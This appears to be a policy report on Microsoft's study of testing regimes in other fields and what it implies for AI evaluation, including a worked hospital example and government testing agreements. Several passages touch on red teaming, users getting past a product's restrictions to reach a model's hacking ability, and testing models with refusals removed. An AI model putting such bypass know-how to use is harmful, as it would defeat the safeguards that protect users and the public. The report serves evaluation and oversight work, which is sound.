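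Gene editing to treat sickle cell anemia can cause unintended changes in a patient's cells that may last a lifetime, so the treatment must go through clinical trials and win FDA approval. With a new variety of a familiar crop, the breeder can throw away a seedling that turns out badly. If the resulting food is essentially the same as food already on the market, the company can notify the FDA and start selling it without prior approval, and the agency can withdraw the product if a problem appears. A single limit on unintended changes would make little sense for both, because a limit strict enough to protect patients could block harmless crops, while a looser one could endanger patients.

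The United States chose this approach in the 1980s, after a debate about whether to regulate biotechnology as such. Charo summed up the result as "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." The approach lets regulators use rules and experience they already have, but new products may not fit the existing categories. For example, the FDA had worked out how to treat edited farm animals under its rules for veterinary drugs, but mosquitoes edited so that they cannot spread dengue fever seemed more like a public health measure. Agencies took some time to agree on who was responsible for them.

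Some disagreements about gene editing would remain even if everyone agreed on the size of the risks. In their case study for Microsoft, Charo and Andy Greenfield write that some people see crop editing as a continuation of traditional breeding, while others see a modern technology and ask whose interests it serves. They also name changes that children would inherit as a particularly contentious use, and a more accurate safety test would not settle whether parents should be allowed to make them.

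Nanoscience, which studies and manipulates matter at extremely small scales, covers an even wider range of products. Materials can behave differently at this size, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and react more easily. In the case study for Microsoft, Jennifer Dionne lists uses in medicines, computer chips, construction materials and food packaging.

The danger of a nanomaterial depends on more than the size of its particles. Particles that carry a drug to particular cells have to enter the body, so testers need to know where they go, how long they stay and what they do to healthy tissue. Nanomaterials inside a computer chip normally stay sealed in the device, so the more pressing questions may be about the factory workers who handle them or what happens when someone throws the device away. Craig Deckard made the same general point on Microsoft's podcast,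 saying that how nanoparticles reach people and how risky the final use is both vary greatly.

Aviation and nuclear energy can set general limits more easily because everyone broadly agrees on what the product is for and which accidents to prevent. A language model may help one person with a poem and another with a decision about cancer treatment, and an error rate that is trivial for the poem could be unacceptable for the treatment decision. This is why Microsoft considers genome editing and nanoscience useful comparisons for AI, and it is a good reason to test AI in its actual uses. This approach also suits a company that supplies AI models to other businesses, because rules based on use would place many of the duties on its customers.

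### Dangers that belong to the model

On Microsoft's podcast, Daniel Kluttz, who runs the company's internal reviews of sensitive uses, welcomed Charo's approach to genome editing but conceded that it does not carry over exactly to AI, because AI applications are built on a general model.

Some dangerous abilities belong to the model itself, whatever its intended use. If a company built a mathematics tutor on a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks, it would probably test whether the tutor explained fractions correctly and treated children appropriately. It might never discover the hacking ability, but a user who got past the tutor's restrictions could. The same would be true of every other product built on the model, and a thief who copied the model would face none of those products' filters. Testing use by use could therefore miss the danger repeatedly. US policy has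 already moved toward testing some models themselves. An executive order proposes assessing those with advanced hacking abilities before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

Genome editing also has some controls that don't depend on a particular use. Charo pointed out that most US universities have biosafety committees, which review research that alters DNA before the work begins, when there may be no product. Her distinction between hazard and risk is also compatible with both kinds of testing. For example, a model's hacking ability is a hazard, and the risk depends on who has access to the model and what tools it has.

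Microsoft accepts that both models and systems need testing, and its red team already tests for dangerous capabilities and attacks finished products. Craig Deckard said on Microsoft's podcast that good practice is probably less developed for testing systems than for testing models. She also said that money and staff are limited, so somebody has to decide what each kind of test is for and who should do it.

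A sensible approach would assign each test to whoever is best able to run it. The developer can check a model once for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any product, so that thousands of customers don't have to repeat work that most of them lack the expertise to do. A hospital that uses the model to summarize patients' records can judge better than the developer can whether the summaries leave out allergies, because that depends on how its doctors write their notes.

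## What Microsoft concluded for AI, what Crampton has said and how others responded

The Office of Responsible AI concluded from the eight fields that AI tests must be rigorous, standardized and interpretable before anyone can rely on them for governance.

### Rigor, standardization and interpretability

Microsoft introduced the three qualities when it released the case studies in June 2025, and Craig Deckard explained them in the last episode of the podcast. Rigor means defining exactly what a test measures and why it matters, and then measuring it in a scientifically valid way. Standardization means using an accepted method, so that results are reliable and consistent. Interpretability means that the people who use a result know how much weight to give it and where it may not hold. (AI researchers usually use this last word for something else, the study of what happens inside a model.)

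Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to summarize patients' notes for the doctors on the next shift, and decides to test the tool on one general ward first.

**Rigor.** The hospital has to define what counts as a failure. "The summary is inaccurate" is too vague, because two doctors could apply it differently. The hospital defines failure as a critical omission, meaning that the summary leaves out something in the notes that could change the patient's treatment in the next 24 hours. A missing penicillin allergy counts, unlike a missing remark about breakfast. Facts the tool makes up would need a separate test.

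**Standardization.** Before seeing any results, the hospital writes down its method. It draws 300 sets of notes at random from the ward's records and runs the tool once on each, with the settings doctors will use. Two doctors separately compare every summary with the notes, and a third settles disagreements. A second hospital can then repeat the test. If it had an AI model grade the summaries instead, it might get a different figure even if the tool performed equally well.

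**Interpretability.** The doctors find 3 critical omissions in the 300 cases, a rate of 1 percent. With so few failures, chance can shift the rate a lot, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 percent to 2.9 percent. If the true rate were 2.9 percent, a sample of 300 would contain three or fewer critical omissions only about one time in forty, and if it were 0.2 percent, three or more would turn up about as rarely. A ward that produces 1,000 summaries a month should therefore be prepared for anything from 2 to 29 critical omissions. Finding 12 in 1,200 cases would give the same 1 percent rate but narrow the interval to about 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

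A larger sample from the same ward would not show whether the result holds in another ward. The interval only accounts for chance in which of this ward's cases were sampled. In intensive care, the notes may be longer, with more abbreviations and medication changes, and the tool might miss far more. The hospital also has to decide whether 1 percent is acceptable. It might be if doctors still read the full notes, or if their own summaries leave out more.

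To make AI testing more rigorous, a Microsoft research group uses methods from social science to check whether an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure. The group found serious gaps in common red-teaming metrics, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report. The company has since released ASSERT, free software that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into tests.

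Craig Deckard thinks standardization would speed up progress the most, because organizations will have to run tests in so many settings. The history of computer security suggests that rigor has to come before standardization. The Orange Book gave evaluators a common set of criteria, but the certified products resisted attack no better than uncertified ones. An AI standard that adopted a poor measure too early could spread it to thousands of companies.

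Such a mistake might also last. Experts from all eight fields told Microsoft that early choices about testing are hard to undo. Stewart Baker, who wrote the cybersecurity case, said these choices often carry the "DNA" of their historical moment. For example, the US government took about three decades to give up broad security evaluations of operating systems, and Europe began revising its medical device rules in 2008 and has still not finished.

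### What the office wants companies and governments to do

Three weeks before the white paper came out, Craig Deckard described her own priorities on Microsoft's podcast, which may not exactly match the paper's formal recommendations to policymakers. She did not ask governments to make testing compulsory or to approve AI before release, either on the podcast or in her June post with Chad Atalla.

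Her first priority was to do more testing of finished systems, because the risk depends so much on where people use them. She acknowledged that testing each use separately seems to take more time, but thought it might also save time, because testers understand the risks better in a real setting. In June, she and Atalla had also made the commercial argument that reliable tests of systems would lead to wider adoption of AI, even for high-risk uses. That may well be true, but a good test will sometimes show that a customer should not buy the product.

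Microsoft has since given an example of testing a product for a particular use. Before releasing Copilot Health, which answers people's health questions, it consulted more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries about whether the product was clear, helpful and safe, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

Craig Deckard also wanted both testing before deployment and monitoring after it, with a deliberate decision about who does which and how each should inform the other. In the invented hospital, nurses might report after the launch that the tool keeps missing allergies recorded in scanned letters. The hospital could then add scanned letters to its test and rerun the test after every update. Microsoft now offers a tool called RAMPART that similarly lets developers turn red teams' findings into tests they can repeat as a system changes.

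Another concern was that small firms cannot spend as much on testing as large ones. Craig Deckard proposed standard methods that such firms can use without having helped to develop them. For example, a company with ten employees that sells appointment software to clinics could run a published test even though it could not assemble a panel of doctors and statisticians. It would still need someone who could tell whether the test suited its product.

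Finally, she called for more partnerships between companies and governments. She praised the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the international network of government testing bodies, which concentrate on models. She also praised Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired specialist testers with companies that deploy AI applications, to examine the consequences in actual use. Of the efforts she named, the pilot is closest to the lesson Microsoft took from genome editing and nanoscience.

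Governments have made more progress on testing models than on testing systems. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance for evaluators on designing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, writing the code, tracking the results and fixing errors. Craig Deckard had asked for this kind of standardization, but the guidance covers only automated evaluations of models. It would give the invented hospital little help in deciding what counts as a critical omission on its ward.

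Craig Deckard said she would next like to study what developers, deployers and users of AI should tell one another about their tests. Microsoft has since begun publishing more of this kind of information. Between January and September 2026 it released 20 documents describing the abilities, limits and safeguards of particular applications and platforms.

### Crampton on testing

Crampton's public statements agree with much of this. In June 2025, just before the case studies came out, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) introduced the company's yearly account of its work on AI. Crampton wrote it with Teresa Hutson, then the Microsoft vice president in charge of trusted technology. In their foreword to the account itself, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), they promised more flexible ways of managing risk, shared norms and effective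 tools. The project may have influenced these aims, since Crampton's office had met the outside experts six months earlier, but she may have held them already.

She was more definite in her September 2026 post on Microsoft's blog, where she wrote that organizations must be able to see what their AI systems are doing, test them and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment." This matches Craig Deckard's view that testing has to continue after release. She also argued for common measures, writing that "we cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently."

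She also went further on AI agents than the project's 2025 posts and podcast did. She wants companies to examine how agents, tools, data and people interact, not just the single model or application. She wrote that much of Microsoft's work now goes into controls such as giving each agent an identity, limiting which tools it may use and monitoring what it does. These controls make sense because nobody can test every combination of tools and tasks in advance. For example, an agent that cannot make payments will not drain a bank account, even if its testers never considered that risk.

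Microsoft has stayed cautious about regulation. Its 2026 report, for which Crampton wrote the foreword, mentions concern that overly broad or prescriptive rules could slow innovation and adoption, and that lasting gaps in the rules could undermine trust.

### The agreements with CAISI and AISI

On 5 May 2026 Crampton announced agreements with CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Under both agreements, government experts will help test Microsoft's most advanced models and the safeguards around them, mainly for dangers to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. The research differs between the two countries:

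- **United States:** Microsoft will work with CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on better adversarial tests, which look for unexpected behavior, ways to misuse a system and ways it can fail. They plan to develop shared datasets and procedures that others can repeat.
- **United Kingdom:** Microsoft and AISI will study how to test for high-risk abilities and whether safeguards against them work. They will also study how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

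The US agreement covers testing before and after release. Google DeepMind and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on the same day, and developers may hand over models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, and testers can find this out more easily when the refusals are removed. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to look for dangers in the model itself, which testing each use separately can miss.

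Crampton compared adversarial testing to checking whether airbags, seatbelts and brakes work in dangerous driving conditions. The comparison explains well why testers should create dangerous conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. But people who attack an AI system learn from failed attempts and try something else, while the physics of a crash stays the same. An AI safeguard that passes a test may therefore fail later, even if nobody has changed it. Cars were not among the eight fields, and American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so the comparison does not involve government approval before sale.

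Crampton argued for involving governments because testing for these risks takes technical, scientific and national security expertise that only bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have. "Only" may be too strong, since Microsoft also uses private specialists in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and judging whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work may require information that no company should have.

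This is a good argument for government testers, but it does not settle what should happen if they find something alarming. Crampton did not mention either institute having the power to stop a release. Microsoft has a memorandum of understanding with CAISI and a collaboration agreement with AISI, and she promised that what the company learns will inform how it designs, tests and deploys its products. This reverses the arrangement for medicines, since governments do some of the testing and the company decides whether to release the product.

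Crampton said that companies cannot test for these dangers properly without governments, which is a stronger claim than Craig Deckard's general support for partnerships. She did not mention the white paper or any of the eight fields. The agreements fit the office's conclusions, but any link between them is an inference. Two competitors signed on the same day, which suggests that something other than Microsoft's study led to the agreements.

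The agreements are part of a wider set of partnerships. Microsoft works with other leading developers on shared testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also contributes to AILuminate, a set of safety and security tests from the nonprofit MLCommons. Institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore are helping to extend these tests to more languages and cultures.

### How others responded

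The white paper seems to have attracted little published comment from experts or policymakers, either favorable or critical.

The 2026 agreements received more attention, at least in the trade press. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* presented Microsoft as one of several companies opening their models to government testers. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) connected the US agreements with national security and AI's growing role in cybersecurity. This coverage is evidence of interest in government testing, but not of the white paper's influence.

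### Whether Microsoft can be trusted to draw the lessons

An obvious objection to the project is that Microsoft has a stake in the rules, yet it chose the fields, commissioned the case studies and drew the lessons. It would gain if governments concluded that strict testing before release is too slow for AI, and it could lead readers to that conclusion by choosing what to emphasize, without saying anything false.

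Microsoft can reasonably reply that outside experts wrote the cases, which anyone can read separately, and that people who had commented on the first study suggested at least some of the added fields. The selection also includes medicines and nuclear energy, which a company avoiding the subject of strict regulation would probably have left out.

The reply supports the case studies better than the lessons Microsoft drew from them, because the experts vouched only for the accounts of their own fields. In two places the company's summary leans further toward lighter regulation than the evidence supports. It understates how binding bank stress tests are in the United States, and how flexible the regulators of medicines, devices and aircraft can be. But the summary also describes strict regimes as providing strong assurance, and some of the experts doubt that their field's methods would work for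 AI. Any bias is therefore modest. A stronger check would be to ask the twelve authors to comment publicly on the white paper, or to have a group without a stake in AI draw its own lessons from the same cases.

The same problem arises when a company pays for or hosts tests of its own models. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe dangers. It is also building a network of outside red-teamers, launched with 18 universities on six continents. These arrangements give the company knowledge it lacks, but outsiders who see only what the company gives them may not know what to ask for.

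In its account of this outside testing, Microsoft says government evaluators will provide feedback the company can act on. Microsoft does not mention evaluators working inside the company or having a right to publish their findings.
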